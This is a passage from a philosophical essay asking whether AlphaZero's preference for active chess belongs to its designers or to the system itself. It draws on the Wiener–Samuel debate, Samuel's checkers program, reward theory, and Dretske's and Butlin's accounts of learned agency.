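*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against this trick: training on hand-made examples of it, repeated training against new attackers, and a different kind of network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same trick. Chess may not contain so simple a trap, but KataGo had played millions of games against itself without finding the flaw, because an opponent with the same blind spot never tries to exploit it.

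## The argument that the style is inherited from the designers

In 1960 the journal *Science* printed an exchange about whose intentions a game-playing program has. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), wrote first. Arthur Samuel of IBM replied four months later. The main example was Samuel's checkers program, which had learned partly by self-play.

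### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Wiener pointed out that checkers programs could beat their own programmers after ten to twenty hours of practice, and concluded that learning machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers. He granted that the list of factors such a machine considers may be rigid, but thought that the machine shows originality in its tactics and even in how it weights its strategy. He added that as automation advances, designers lose sight of a machine's "real tactical intentions".

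One of Wiener's examples shows that losing control of a machine is different from being surprised by its preferences. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He has lost control, but the factory is still doing exactly what he told it to. Wiener's remark about weighting is more relevant to whether a machine's preferences belong to its designers, because a weighting of strategic factors is a set of preferences, and nobody had chosen the checkers program's weighting.

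Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* quotes the core of Samuel's reply, in which he wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. The intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's, specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer also specified. Samuel thought the only alternatives to this view were to believe in magic or to believe that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

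Samuel's slogan is true if it means that everything a program does has causes in its code, data and hardware. Denying that would mean believing in magic. But his conclusion requires the stronger claim that every apparent intention in a program comes from a programmer's intention. A program's preference could have ordinary causes without matching anything a programmer had in mind. That would involve no magic and imply nothing about the human will.

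The two men disagreed less about final goals. Wiener urged people to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really desire, so he too assumed that people put it there. His earlier view had been closer to Samuel's. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, quotes a 1952 article in which Wiener wrote that the dangers of machines were not those of an independent will. Samuel did not adopt Wiener's later view, and thought that the computer's record had shown Wiener's fears to be largely unjustified. But that judgement concerns how much harm computers had done by 1981, and Wiener could still have been right about originality even if he was wrong about the harm.

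### How the checkers program learned

Samuel's 1959 paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* described how his program worked. It searched at least three moves ahead, and further if captures were pending. It then scored the positions it reached and worked backwards, assuming each side would choose its best move. The score was a weighted sum of features, as in older versions of Stockfish, plus a separate value for being ahead in pieces.

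Samuel wrote 38 features for the program, which used 16 at a time and kept the other 22 in reserve. One was a simple measure of mobility that counted the squares a side could move to. Another counted the men in the centre, and a third counted the holes in a side's formation. Samuel took some features from checkers lore and found a few more or less by accident. Some ideas that experts seemed to use are missing because he could not define them well enough to program them.

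Samuel did not know how much each feature mattered, or in many cases whether it was good or bad. The program had to find this out by acting as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights for the next game, though Samuel later required Alpha to win a majority of games first. If Alpha lost too often, usually three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero so that it would not stay stuck with poor weights.

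To adjust the weights, Alpha compared the score it had given a position with the score that looking ahead produced one move later. If the position turned out better than Alpha had thought, the features that had counted in its favour deserved more weight. For each feature the program kept a running average C of how often the feature had pointed in the right direction:

new C = C + (s − C) / N

Here s is +1 if the feature's contribution to the score had the same sign as the change in the score, and −1 if the signs were opposite. N depends on how often the program has used the feature and stays between 16 and 256. With C at 0.30 and N at 16, for example, one success raises C to about 0.34 and one failure lowers it to about 0.22. A feature's weight rises steeply with C. In one of Samuel's lists, a feature with a C of 0.45 has a weight of 2¹⁸, and one with a C of 0.40 has a weight of 2¹⁶, a quarter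 as much. Features that stay at the bottom go back to the reserve list, and others replace them.

During the first 28 games, at least 20 different features had the program's largest weight at some point. Two of them later returned to the top with the opposite sign, so the program now rewarded what it had earlier penalised, or the reverse. After Samuel revised the procedure, the weights became much more stable. By the end of 42 games, the program had dropped both plain counts of mobility, but six of its twelve most heavily weighted features combined mobility with something else in a yes-or-no test. The one with the largest weight combined mobility with control of the centre.

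The program also had a recognisable way of playing. Samuel reports that it never learned to play conventionally and opened weakly, but played a good middle game and usually won quickly once it was a piece ahead. Another version, which memorised positions instead of adjusting weights, learned to imitate masters' openings but played the middle game badly. Neither was very strong by expert standards, and the program still could not outplay checkers masters when Samuel wrote the follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*.

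Wiener was right about the weights, which Samuel had not chosen and could not have predicted. But Samuel had already decided which feature of a position each weight applied to, as Stockfish's programmers had for the weights they tuned automatically.

Some of the program's preferences came directly from Samuel. He kept the value of pieces out of the learning process and fixed the worth of a king relative to an ordinary man at three to two. He also arranged the calculation so that the program would trade pieces when it was ahead and avoid trades when it was behind, which he described as well-known good practice. A human player with the same habit would count as having a simple, practical style. Samuel shared the habit, meant the program to have it and wrote the code that produced it.

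Samuel did not let the program learn the value of pieces, because if that term had taken the opposite sign, the program would have learned to play better and better give-away checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces. He therefore regarded the sign as one of the instructions that define the program's task. Fixing the value also prevented a trivial solution. Alpha's only standard was the agreement between its earlier and later evaluations, and it could otherwise have achieved perfect agreement by valuing something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board.

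### When nobody supplies the features

Samuel knew that readers might want the program to invent its own features, but wrote that nobody had yet found a satisfactory way to do this. His own attempts to score positions by abstract properties, without the usual checkers concepts, had all failed. He expected randomly connected networks that learn from reward and punishment to lead eventually to general-purpose learning machines, but thought practical ones were a long way off. AlphaZero learns in much the same way as those networks, and its designers didn't need to supply most of what Samuel did.

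| | Samuel's checkers program | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Features for judging positions | 38, all written by Samuel | None |
| Value of pieces | Fixed by Samuel | Learned |
| What training changes | Which features count, how much, and in which direction | Every parameter of the network |
| Standard for correcting evaluations | The program's own later evaluations | The result of the game |
| Opponent in self-play | A copy with fixed weights | Itself |

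AlphaZero's reward serves both purposes that the value of pieces served in Samuel's program. It defines the task, since reversing it would produce a program that learns to lose, and it ties the value output to something outside the network. The designers therefore did not need to tell AlphaZero that pieces are worth having, and it could learn for itself what they are worth and when to give them up.

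Samuel's phrase "subsidiary intentions" is harder to apply to AlphaZero than to his own program. He intended his program to win and to find out which of 38 considerations helped. A heavy weight on mobility and the centre carries out the second intention, and uses considerations he had written down. AlphaZero's designers intended only that it win, and gave it no such list. If its preference for active pieces is a subsidiary intention of theirs, it has to derive from that intention alone.

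### The argument in steps

Samuel's position can be restated for AlphaZero as follows:

1. The designers fixed AlphaZero's final goal, winning, and that goal is theirs.
2. AlphaZero's style exists because it serves that goal.
3. Whatever serves a goal belongs to whoever owns the goal.
4. So AlphaZero's style belongs to its designers.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first premise is hard to dispute, since the designers chose the reward and wanted the program to win. The second is true of only part of the style. Some habits depend on the random seed, and others, such as drifting in won positions, persist only because the reward does not penalise them. But the preference for activity may well exist because it helps the program win, and Jebari and Lundborg's view of derived desires would support that. If so, whether the argument succeeds for that preference depends on the third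 premise.

### Popa on sub-goals

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the philosopher Elena Popa defends a similar argument for AI systems in general. Popa accepts that some systems are autonomous in a fairly strong sense, since they pursue goals in changing surroundings without having all the relevant knowledge in advance. They might even set goals for themselves. But any such goals would be sub-goals, which help the system achieve the higher-level goals that people set through its design.

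Popa also allows such systems a minimal kind of agency. A minimal agent is distinct from its environment, acts there by itself, and acts according to some goal or norm. In Popa's view, an AI system can meet all three conditions, but its goal belongs to the people involved in researching, designing and approving the system. Only more advanced agents, such as human adults, pursue goals of their own.

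Popa's main example is software that monitors a user's mental health. When the evidence is unclear, it overestimates the risk of self-harm and advises the user to seek help. Popa argues that the software's workings alone cannot explain this caution, which makes sense only given the designers' goal of encouraging people to seek help.

The example is persuasive because Popa treats behaviour under uncertainty as a question of design. Someone decided, or should have decided, that a false alarm is better than a missed warning. Suppose instead that nobody considered this. The designers rewarded the software when users were doing better a month later, and it became cautious in training because users tended to do better after cautious advice. The goal of helping people would still explain why the caution survived, but the designers need not have wanted it, and some might think that false alarms do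 more harm than good. AlphaZero's preference for activity resembles this second kind of caution.

Popa's larger aim is to show that people remain responsible for what learning systems do. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that such systems create a responsibility gap, because neither the programmer nor the operator controls what the machine learns. In one of his examples, a toy robot learns to run around the apartment and injures a child in a collision. Popa answers that running around served the intended goal of entertaining the child but broke a safety norm that the designers should have built in or tested for.

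That seems the right verdict, but it does not need the third premise. The designers are responsible for the collision even though they never wanted a robot that charges around. Their responsibility comes from what they should have foreseen or checked, whether or not the robot's habits belong to them. Popa also agrees with Matthias that people should not be blamed for what they could not fully control, and would often divide responsibility between designers and the institutions that approve a system. So Popa's cases support the inherited view as a claim about credit and blame, but they do not show that the designers held the preferences their systems learned.

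### A designer with preferences and an agent with a reward

A mathematical treatment of reward can show exactly what a designer's goal implies about style. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examines computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that all goals amount to maximising the expected total of some reward. The paper defines a goal as a preference relation. Given any two possible histories, or any two lotteries over histories, whoever has the goal either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

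Bowling and colleagues distinguish two cases. With subjective goals, the agent that learns also holds the preferences. With objective goals, a designer holds the preferences and gives a separate agent a reward that reflects them. AlphaZero's training looks like the second case.

Their main theorem states when a reward can express a goal. The preferences must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory. They must be complete, so that they compare every pair of lotteries, and transitive, so that they never run in a circle. The other two axioms, independence and continuity, govern how preferences behave when lotteries are mixed. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom about time: putting the same step in front of two histories must multiply the difference between them by a fixed factor. Preferences satisfy all five if and only if they can be written in the form

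u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

where t is a single step, h is the history that follows it, r(t) is the reward for the step, γ(t) is the factor for that step, between 0 and 1, and u measures how good a history is. For a game of AlphaZero's, r is 0 at every move except the last and γ is 1 until the game ends, so the value of a whole game is simply its result.

A designer with exactly these preferences has no opinion about how AlphaZero should win. A win full of sacrifices and a win by slow manoeuvring both have a value of 1. But Bowling and colleagues also define preferences between policies, according to the histories that each policy tends to produce. Here are three styles with invented results against the same opponent:

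| Style | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.20 |
| Quiet | 20% | 75% | 5% | 0.15 |
| Patient | 25% | 70% | 5% | 0.20 |

The designer prefers the active style to the quiet one because its result is higher (0.20 against 0.15), and would do so even without having heard of active chess. In this sense the third premise is partly true, since anyone who cares about results is committed to ranking styles by them.

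The same calculation shows that the designer's goal accounts for little of the style. The designer is indifferent between the active and patient styles, so if training produces an active player rather than a patient one, that difference does not come from the designer's goal. The ranking of active above quiet play comes from the goal together with facts about chess that the designer may not know. Under different rules, quiet play might score better, and the ranking would be reversed even though the designer's goal was the same.

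The designer in the theorem is also an idealisation. Completeness requires the designer to prefer one lottery or be indifferent in every pair, including pairs produced by styles that nobody has imagined. Bowling and colleagues point out that indifference differs from having no preference at all. Most real designers have no preference at all about unheard-of ways of playing chess. The claim that DeepMind's researchers already preferred the active style before training assumes that they had the idealised designer's complete preferences.

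Bowling and colleagues distinguish the expression of a goal from the behaviour that emerges in its pursuit, and they do not claim that a designer owns whatever the agent learns. Their definition of a goal makes no reference to the environment, so an agent still has to learn what works there. On their definitions, AlphaZero's designers had a goal, and the preference for activity was part of what the agent learned in pursuing it.

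### Whether means belong to the owner of the end

Outside computing, people often have goals that others pursue with tactics of their own. Suppose a woman hires a lawyer to help her keep a strip of garden that her neighbour claims. The lawyer says very little in court and lets the neighbour's witnesses contradict each other. The lawyer does this to serve the client's goal, but the tactics are still the lawyer's, and the client may not understand them.

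The lawyer example shows that the third premise is false as a general rule. A defender of the inherited view can fairly object that the lawyer has ideas of her own and AlphaZero may not, so the example doesn't show that AlphaZero owns its style as the lawyer owns her tactics. But the defender still has to weaken the premise, perhaps by saying that the means belong to the owner of the end unless someone else with a mind chose them. Since nobody else chose AlphaZero's style, it would then belong to the designers by default.

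This assumes that the means must belong to someone. Suppose a gardener wants to cover an ugly wall, plants ivy at the foot of it and cuts back every shoot that grows in another direction. After some years the ivy has reached the top by climbing the drainpipe. The route serves the gardener's goal. It also exists partly because of the gardener's cutting, and no other mind chose it. Yet it would be strange to say that the gardener favoured the drainpipe. The gardener may have been looking only at how much of the wall was still bare, much as AlphaZero's designers rewarded only results. (If the drainpipe comes down, the gardener will have to pay for it, but that is again a matter of responsibility.)

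Wiener retells W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200. Soon afterwards, an official from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending him £200. Wiener uses the story to warn that magic, like a machine, may carry out a wish literally. The story is also a counterexample to the third premise, because the son's death was the means to the father's goal, but the father did not want his son to die.

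The defender can reply that the father would have ruled this out if he had thought of it, while DeepMind's researchers had nothing against active pieces. That seems true, but it changes the premise again. A means now belongs to the owner of the end only if the owner would accept it. Serving the designers' goal is then no longer enough to make AlphaZero's style theirs, and the argument depends on their attitude to the style itself.

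The third premise also gives the style too many owners. If investors backed DeepMind to make money, and AlphaZero's daring games attracted attention that helped, then the style served the investors' goal and belongs to them as well. By the same reasoning, it belongs to a club player who cheats by secretly copying AlphaZero's moves, because it serves the player's goal of winning. One could exclude the cheat by requiring that the person with the goal set up the process that produced the means. But the gardener met this requirement, so it would not solve the problem with the ivy.

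### General intentions and later approval

The best reply for the inherited view is that an intention can cover things nobody foresaw. Suppose a man asks a friend to bring back whatever fish is freshest, and the friend returns with mackerel. The man got what he asked for, even if he never thought about mackerel. AlphaZero's designers likewise intended it to find whatever moves win, and those include moves that make pieces active.

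The reply is correct that buying the mackerel did what the man wanted, and that AlphaZero's active play did what its designers wanted. But this does not give the man a preference for mackerel over bream. If the bream had been fresher, his friend would have bought that, and it would have carried out his intention just as well. AlphaZero's designers would similarly have been satisfied by a quiet style that won as many games, so their intention does not make its preference a preference for activity.

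A general intention to build a program that wins does set a standard, since a losing style would fail to meet it. Samuel's intention determined more about how his checkers program played, because he had listed 38 features of a position that might matter and the program chose from that list.

The other reply is that the designers welcomed AlphaZero's style. DeepMind's announcement drew attention to the early sacrifices, and Silver called the program's insights creative. Approval can change whose act something is. If a neighbour sells your old bicycle without asking and you accept the money, you have made the sale your own and can't demand the bicycle back. But the sale was still the neighbour's idea, and the neighbour had it before you had any view of the matter.

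The same timing problem arises for AlphaZero, because the preference was in the network before any designer had studied the finished program's games. If the designers' approval made the preference theirs, it belonged to nobody until they looked at the games. If they had found the games ugly, it would never have been theirs, even though the network would have been identical. Horst's definition also requires the liking to have helped cause the preference, and a liking that began after training could not have done so.

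Approval would matter more if it affected which program DeepMind kept. Suppose DeepMind had trained ten networks of equal strength and kept the one whose games its researchers most enjoyed. Their taste would then partly explain why the program favors active pieces. This probably did not happen with AlphaZero, since DeepMind seems to have chosen its settings for strength. Something similar happens when a Leela user raises the contempt setting to get sharper games. The play is sharper because the user wanted it to be, so the inherited view describes that preference well, except that it comes from the user rather than a designer.

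The argument succeeds most clearly in the causal sense, one of the four in which a program's goal can belong to its designers. It also succeeds for credit and blame, as long as the designers get credit for the method and not for thinking of this style of play.

The argument fails if it means that the designers shared AlphaZero's preference for activity, because they wanted wins and would have accepted them in any style. It half succeeds in the remaining sense, that the designers' intentions determine what a goal is for and what counts as success. Their choice of reward determines whether the preference for activity is a good one, but nothing they intended makes it a preference for activity. Samuel's definitions also determined what his checkers program's preferences were for, so his answer to Wiener fits his own program better than it fits AlphaZero.

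## The argument that learning makes the preferences the system's own

Samuel decided which board feature each weight in his checkers program applied to before the program learned anything, but nobody did this for AlphaZero's network. If the network's preference for active pieces really is a preference for activity, something other than a designer's intention must make it one, and on the learned view training does. Fred Dretske developed a theory of how learning could do this, chiefly in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). On his theory, learning can give a system's internal state a meaning and also make the system behave as it does because of that meaning.

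### How learning gives behaviour a reason

In Dretske's sense, a damp patch on a ceiling indicates a leaking pipe if such patches appear there only when the pipe leaks, whether or not anyone notices. Indication cannot be false, because a patch that an overflowing bath could also cause would not indicate a leaking pipe. A representation can be false, so it must be more than an indication. Dretske holds that a state represents something if its function is to indicate that thing. People give a thermostat's sensor its function, but Dretske thinks learning can assign such functions without anyone's help.

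Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, states the theory as three conditions that make a system's behaviour an action:

1. An internal state R is correlated with some feature E of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce the behaviour when it is in state R.
3. It learns this partly because R is correlated with E.

Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird tries some, finds them palatable, and forms a link between the visual state and pecking. The link formed because the state correlated with the presence of pellets, so the state now has the function of indicating them. Dretske is willing to say that the bird believes there are pellets in front of it.

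The third condition requires that the state control behavior because of what it means. A shout of "help" can set off an avalanche, but any other word would have done the same. The bird's visual state, by contrast, controls its pecking because of the correlation that gives the state its meaning. Dretske distinguishes between triggering and structuring causes. When a doorbell rings, the visitor's finger is the triggering cause, and the electrician's wiring, which connected the button to a bell rather than a gate, is the structuring cause. In the bird's case, a pellet triggers the peck, and past learning is the structuring cause because it explains why pellets lead to pecks.

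### A state that tracks king safety

Suppose AlphaZero's network contains a pattern of activations K that equals 1 when the king of the side to move is exposed and 0 otherwise. To keep the calculation simple, let K contribute w · K to the value output, with w starting at 0, and ignore everything else that affects the value. Suppose also that players with exposed kings win 25% of their training games, draw 20% and lose 55%, which makes their average result −0.30.

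Training reduces the squared error (z − v)², so with a step of 0.2 the average change in w is

0.2 · 2 · (−0.30 − w)

The first update takes w from 0 to −0.12, the second to about −0.19, and after ten it is very close to −0.30. If K had tracked a feature that made no difference to results, the average result would have been 0 and w would have stayed near 0. The network therefore learns to give K a negative weight because K tracks exposed kings and exposed kings lead to losses, as Dretske's third condition requires.

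AlphaZero would then avoid exposing its own king and look for positions that expose its opponent's. In the queen sacrifice described earlier, White stands better only because Black's pawn has moved to h6 and left the king vulnerable. If a state like K lowered Black's value at the end of that line, then on Dretske's theory the reason for the sacrifice was that it left Black's king exposed, and no designer had that reason.

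The evidence that AlphaZero has such a state is incomplete. McGrath and colleagues found that many of Stockfish's concepts became readable from the network during training, and that king safety helped to predict its value output. This supports the first condition. The other two require the state to affect what the network does, and nobody has changed a king-safety state in AlphaZero to test this. In Leela, Sandmann and colleagues changed a direction related to the opponent's threats, and the choice of moves changed too.

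It may also be unclear what the state represents. An exposed king usually has few pawns in front of it, and if the two always went together in training, the games would not determine which of them K represented. (There is a similar ambiguity between pellets and small red objects in the bird's case.) This makes it harder to say exactly what AlphaZero prefers, but it does not support the inherited view, because the designers supplied neither preference.

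### Why learning should count for more than design

In 1991 Daniel Dennett asked why learning, rather than evolution or design, has to establish the link between the state and the behaviour. Engineers connect the parts of a thermostat to the furnace because those parts correlate with temperature. Butlin considers the reply that, without the learning requirement, thermostats and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, would be agents. He calls this reply unsatisfying, and it does seem to assume the verdict that Dennett wanted Dretske to justify.

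One reason to treat learning differently from design is that learning can respond to a correlation that no designer believes in. The correlation between a thermostat's sensor and the temperature explains the wiring only because an engineer believed in it, and the engineer would have wired the thermostat the same way if that belief had been false. In AlphaZero's training, exposed kings changed the weights by changing the results of games, and they would have done so even if nobody at DeepMind had heard of king safety. This does not distinguish learning from evolution, which also works without a designer's beliefs.

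Butlin suggests that a further justification might come from autonomy, as Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define it in their textbook on artificial intelligence. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) quotes their definition, on which an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it "relies on the prior knowledge of its designer" instead of its own percepts and learning. Autonomy in this sense comes in degrees. Deep Blue relied on its programmers' knowledge that rooks belong on open files. Samuel's program relied on Samuel for its list of features but learned which ones helped. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of chess but no knowledge of how to play well.

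This definition concerns knowledge, and one might object that the question is about goals. AlphaZero depends on its designers for the goal of winning as much as Deep Blue did. But its preference for activity seems to be mainly a judgement about what wins, and a judgement belongs to whoever makes it. An editor who sends a critic to a restaurant wants a verdict, but the verdict is the critic's. DeepMind's researchers likewise wanted good evaluations of positions but didn't make the evaluations themselves. Someone may reply that a network, unlike a critic, has no mind and makes no judgements. If so, there is no judgement for anyone to own, which supports the projected view rather than the inherited one.

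### Butlin's amendment

Butlin accepts the learning requirement but thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. His counterexample is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, AlexNet gives each category a probability for each image, and the training procedure compares these probabilities with the correct label and adjusts the network. Because some pattern of activity comes to correlate with pictures of pandas, the network learns to answer "panda" when that pattern occurs. AlexNet meets all three conditions, yet it isn't trying to achieve anything. It has the function of classifying images, much as a heart has the function of pumping blood, and neither is an agent.

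AlexNet learned by supervised learning, so unlike a reinforcement learner, it was given the right answer for each input. Butlin also points out that AlexNet's answer has no effect on which picture comes next, whereas a move in a game changes the situation the player faces next. A reinforcement learner therefore has to find actions that lead to good situations, including actions that bring no immediate reward.

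Q-learning, a common method of reinforcement learning, shows how a system can do this. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if the system takes action a in state s. After each action it moves the estimate in the direction of

R + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new state, a′ is the best action there according to the current estimates, and γ is a factor that reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose that opening a door earns nothing but leads to a room where picking up a coin earns 1. All estimates start at 0, and γ is 1. The first time through, only the estimate for picking up the coin rises. The next time, opening the door leads to a state with a positive estimate, so its own estimate rises as well. The system comes to open the door because of what it can do afterwards.

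Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental and builds it into his definition. An entity is an agent if and only if

1. a process that involves learning has led it to match at least some of its outputs to its inputs; and
2. that process takes account of instrumental value, meaning that information about how outputs affect later inputs influences it, and that its function is to bring about a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes.

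For AlphaZero, an episode is a game and the feedback is the result. Butlin intends the account to cover goals too, so that all agents have goals and nothing else does. He adds that having a goal in this sense is not the same as having a goal in mind, as a person does.

| System | What it does | Agent, for Butlin |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Learns the right answer to each separate input | No |
| Bandit solver | Learns which of several slot machines pays best, where playing one does not change the situation | No |
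| Planner | Calculates the best actions from a model that the programmer supplied | No |
| Q-learner | Passes credit for a reward back to earlier actions | Yes |
| R-Max | Learns a model of its environment and looks ahead with it | Yes |
| Monte Carlo control | Averages the total rewards that followed each action, then favours the better actions | Yes |

### Whether AlphaZero learns or only plans

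AlphaZero is not one of Butlin's examples, but it shares features with several rows of the table. It trains its value output on the final results of games, much as Monte Carlo control learns from total rewards. Butlin counts Monte Carlo control as sufficient for agency even though the method keeps no record of which states its actions lead to.

The policy output looks more like AlexNet. Its training target for each stored position is the search proportions π, and its output for one position does not affect which comes next, so this step alone is supervised learning. But the targets come from AlphaZero's own search, which chooses moves by comparing where they lead, and the improved policy output then guides later searches. The policy network on its own therefore imitates the search, but it is part of an agent if the system includes the search and self-play. The network, search and self-play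 all contribute to any preference for activity that appears in the moves, so the larger system seems the right one to assess.

The rules of chess cause more trouble for this argument, because AlphaZero's programmers gave it a complete model of the game. Butlin defines planning as using a model provided by the programmer to find the best policy, and he denies that planners are agents because they do not learn. One could therefore argue that AlphaZero's nine hours of training were all planning, in which it worked out what the rules implied.

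This objection overlooks that a chess game played inside a computer is a real chess game, whereas a simulated flight takes nobody anywhere. In its search, AlphaZero uses the rules as a model to examine moves it may never play. In self-play, the same rules are its environment, where it makes moves, reaches a result and changes in response. The rules also imply far more than the programmers knew. A teacher who explains the axioms of geometry has not taught every theorem that follows from them.

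AlphaZero also differs from a pure planner because its search rarely reaches the end of the game and so relies on learned estimates. It therefore seems to meet Butlin's definition, although less clearly than R-Max does. MuZero, which matched AlphaZero's strength while learning its own model, is a clearer case than AlphaZero. It would be strange if a style of play belonged to MuZero but the same style did not belong to AlphaZero, just because AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules of the game.

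### What a learned preference is for

Butlin's account assigns functions to the parts of a system and goals only to the whole. It builds on a standard theory in the philosophy of biology, according to which a trait's function is the effect for which selection preserved it. Nicholas Shea extends this theory to learning from feedback, which also preserves features because of their effects. If AlphaZero's preference for activity persisted because it helped to win games, then the preference has the selected function of helping to win games.

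That gives the preference a standard of success independent of what any designer meant by it. On Butlin's account, AlphaZero's goal is a good result, and the preference for activity serves that goal without being a goal itself. The learned view therefore treats the preference much as the deflationary reading does, as a means to winning, but adds that both the preference and the goal of winning are the system's own.

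An effect can explain why something persists without being its function. The philosopher Christopher Boorse gives a well-known example in which a leak in a gas hose persists because the escaping gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it, although poisoning people is not the leak's function.

Self-play can preserve mistakes in a similar way, since a network avoids the positions it underrates. Such an error survives because of its effect on play, but avoiding correction is not its function. On Shea's account it has no function here, because it persisted through a lack of feedback, not through learning from feedback.

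Some of AlphaZero's other habits also have no function, such as one training run's preference for a6 over the Berlin in the Ruy Lopez. If the two moves are equally good, winning more games doesn't explain the preference. Although this habit is in the network and no designer put it there, the learned view applies to it less well than to the preference for activity, provided that the preference for activity helps AlphaZero win.

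### If the designers built the learning

One possible objection is that whatever AlphaZero's learning procedure produced belongs to DeepMind, because DeepMind designed the procedure. Butlin accepts that every real form of learning originates in natural selection or in someone's design, and that forms of learning therefore have functions themselves. He thinks this supports his view, because it makes it more plausible that learning sets genuine standards of success.

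But designing a process does not require knowing what it will produce. In *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works*, Dretske (2000) recalls that his son assembled a television from a kit by following the manual and learned nothing about how television works. Chan and colleagues reject the view that designers fully control AI systems. They count "underspecification", in which a person gives the system a goal without saying how to reach it, as one mark of agency. They still insist that people remain responsible for the harm these systems do.

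The designers would have a much better claim to AlphaZero's preferences if they had trained it differently. Suppose DeepMind had wanted to see active chess and had therefore added 0.01 to the reward for every legal move available to AlphaZero at the end of its turn. AlphaZero would still have learned its preference for active play from experience, and the preference would satisfy both Dretske's conditions and Butlin's. But the designers would also have wanted that preference and chosen the reward to produce it. Learning can therefore make a preference the system's own without making it any less the designers'. The designers' actual claim is weak because they had no such preference, not merely because AlphaZero learned.

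Dretske would have rejected this use of his theory. Butlin reports that in 1993 Dretske called genuine artificial intelligence impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and nothing artificial gets its abilities that way. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske's own *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in neural networks. AlphaZero seems to be a counterexample to the claim that nothing artificial learns its abilities. Its designers made a network with random parameters and no strategic preferences, and the preferences developed only as it played.

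McNamara's *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) objects to Dretske on other grounds. A system can acquire a new state that already represents something, or a state it already has can start to represent something. The paper therefore proposes that engineers could build in states that represent nothing at first but are "destined" to represent something once the machine is in use. The argument about AlphaZero requires a weaker claim, because nobody built in its king-safety state, if it has one.

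Dretske's denial is more convincing when applied to copies. If DeepMind loads the finished network onto a new computer, that computer has the preferences immediately, without ever having played a training game. Butlin says that his claims concern particular implementations, so copies pose a difficulty for him too. But AlphaZero's training already relied on copies. Thousands of processors played the games with the latest network while others adjusted it, so no single machine both played and learned. It therefore makes more sense to trace the history of the parameters than that of a computer. Copying the file preserves what training produced, and training still explains why the copy plays as it does.

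### After training stops

AlphaZero's network stopped changing when its training ended, before its matches against Stockfish. If an agent is something that can learn from the effects of its actions, then AlphaZero was no longer an agent when it played those matches.

Butlin prefers to define agents by their actions, and actions by their causes. The moves in the matches resulted from learning that was sensitive to instrumental value, so on his view they are still actions. A system also becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of what it does. This seems right for preferences in general. Someone who loses the ability to form new memories in middle age can go on preferring Brahms to Wagner, and the preference is still their own.

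One could instead ignore history and ask whether the system reasons before it acts. AlphaZero would do well on this test, since it examines many lines of play before every move. In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin argues that reinforcement learning systems that search ahead with a model of their environment can reasonably be said to act for reasons. But search alone would not distinguish AlphaZero from Deep Blue, which also searched but had preferences written by its programmers. Butlin's own objection to this test is that neither AlexNet nor a Q-learning Atari player reasons much before producing an output, although only the Atari player acts to gain later rewards. Both comparisons suggest that history has to be part of the account.

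### The same moves without the history

If being an agent depends on a program's history, two programs could play identically but only one of them would be an agent. Someone could record AlphaZero's choices in billions of positions and train a new network to predict them. With enough data and a large enough network, the copy might play just as AlphaZero does, including its sacrifices, without ever having learned from the result of a game.

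Ruoss and colleagues did something similar with Stockfish 16. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which gave them 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained networks to predict these estimates, with the positions shuffled. The finished program scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without any search.

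The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It solved 95.4% of the test puzzles, almost as many as AlphaZero with search. In the researchers' tournament it was rated 2299, compared with 2470 for AlphaZero with search and 2711 for the version of Stockfish that had produced the estimates. Leela's policy output alone was rated 2292, so an imitator and a network trained through self-play were about equally strong without search. Later work has used the same approach. With the same set-up, *Stop Regressing* (2024) reports closing the puzzle gap to AlphaZero with search by changing the form of the training targets, and *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a searchless network that learned from Stockfish 17.

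None of these networks is a perfect copy. Ruoss and colleagues found that a smaller network, with 9 million parameters, chose Stockfish's best move in about 63% of positions. A network of the same size trained only on Stockfish's chosen moves, instead of its estimates for every move, chose Stockfish's best move in 56.7% of positions and solved fewer puzzles, mostly because it had much less training data. Agreement on the best move is a rough measure of style, since two moves may be equally good, but it suggests that imitation loses some of the original's style.

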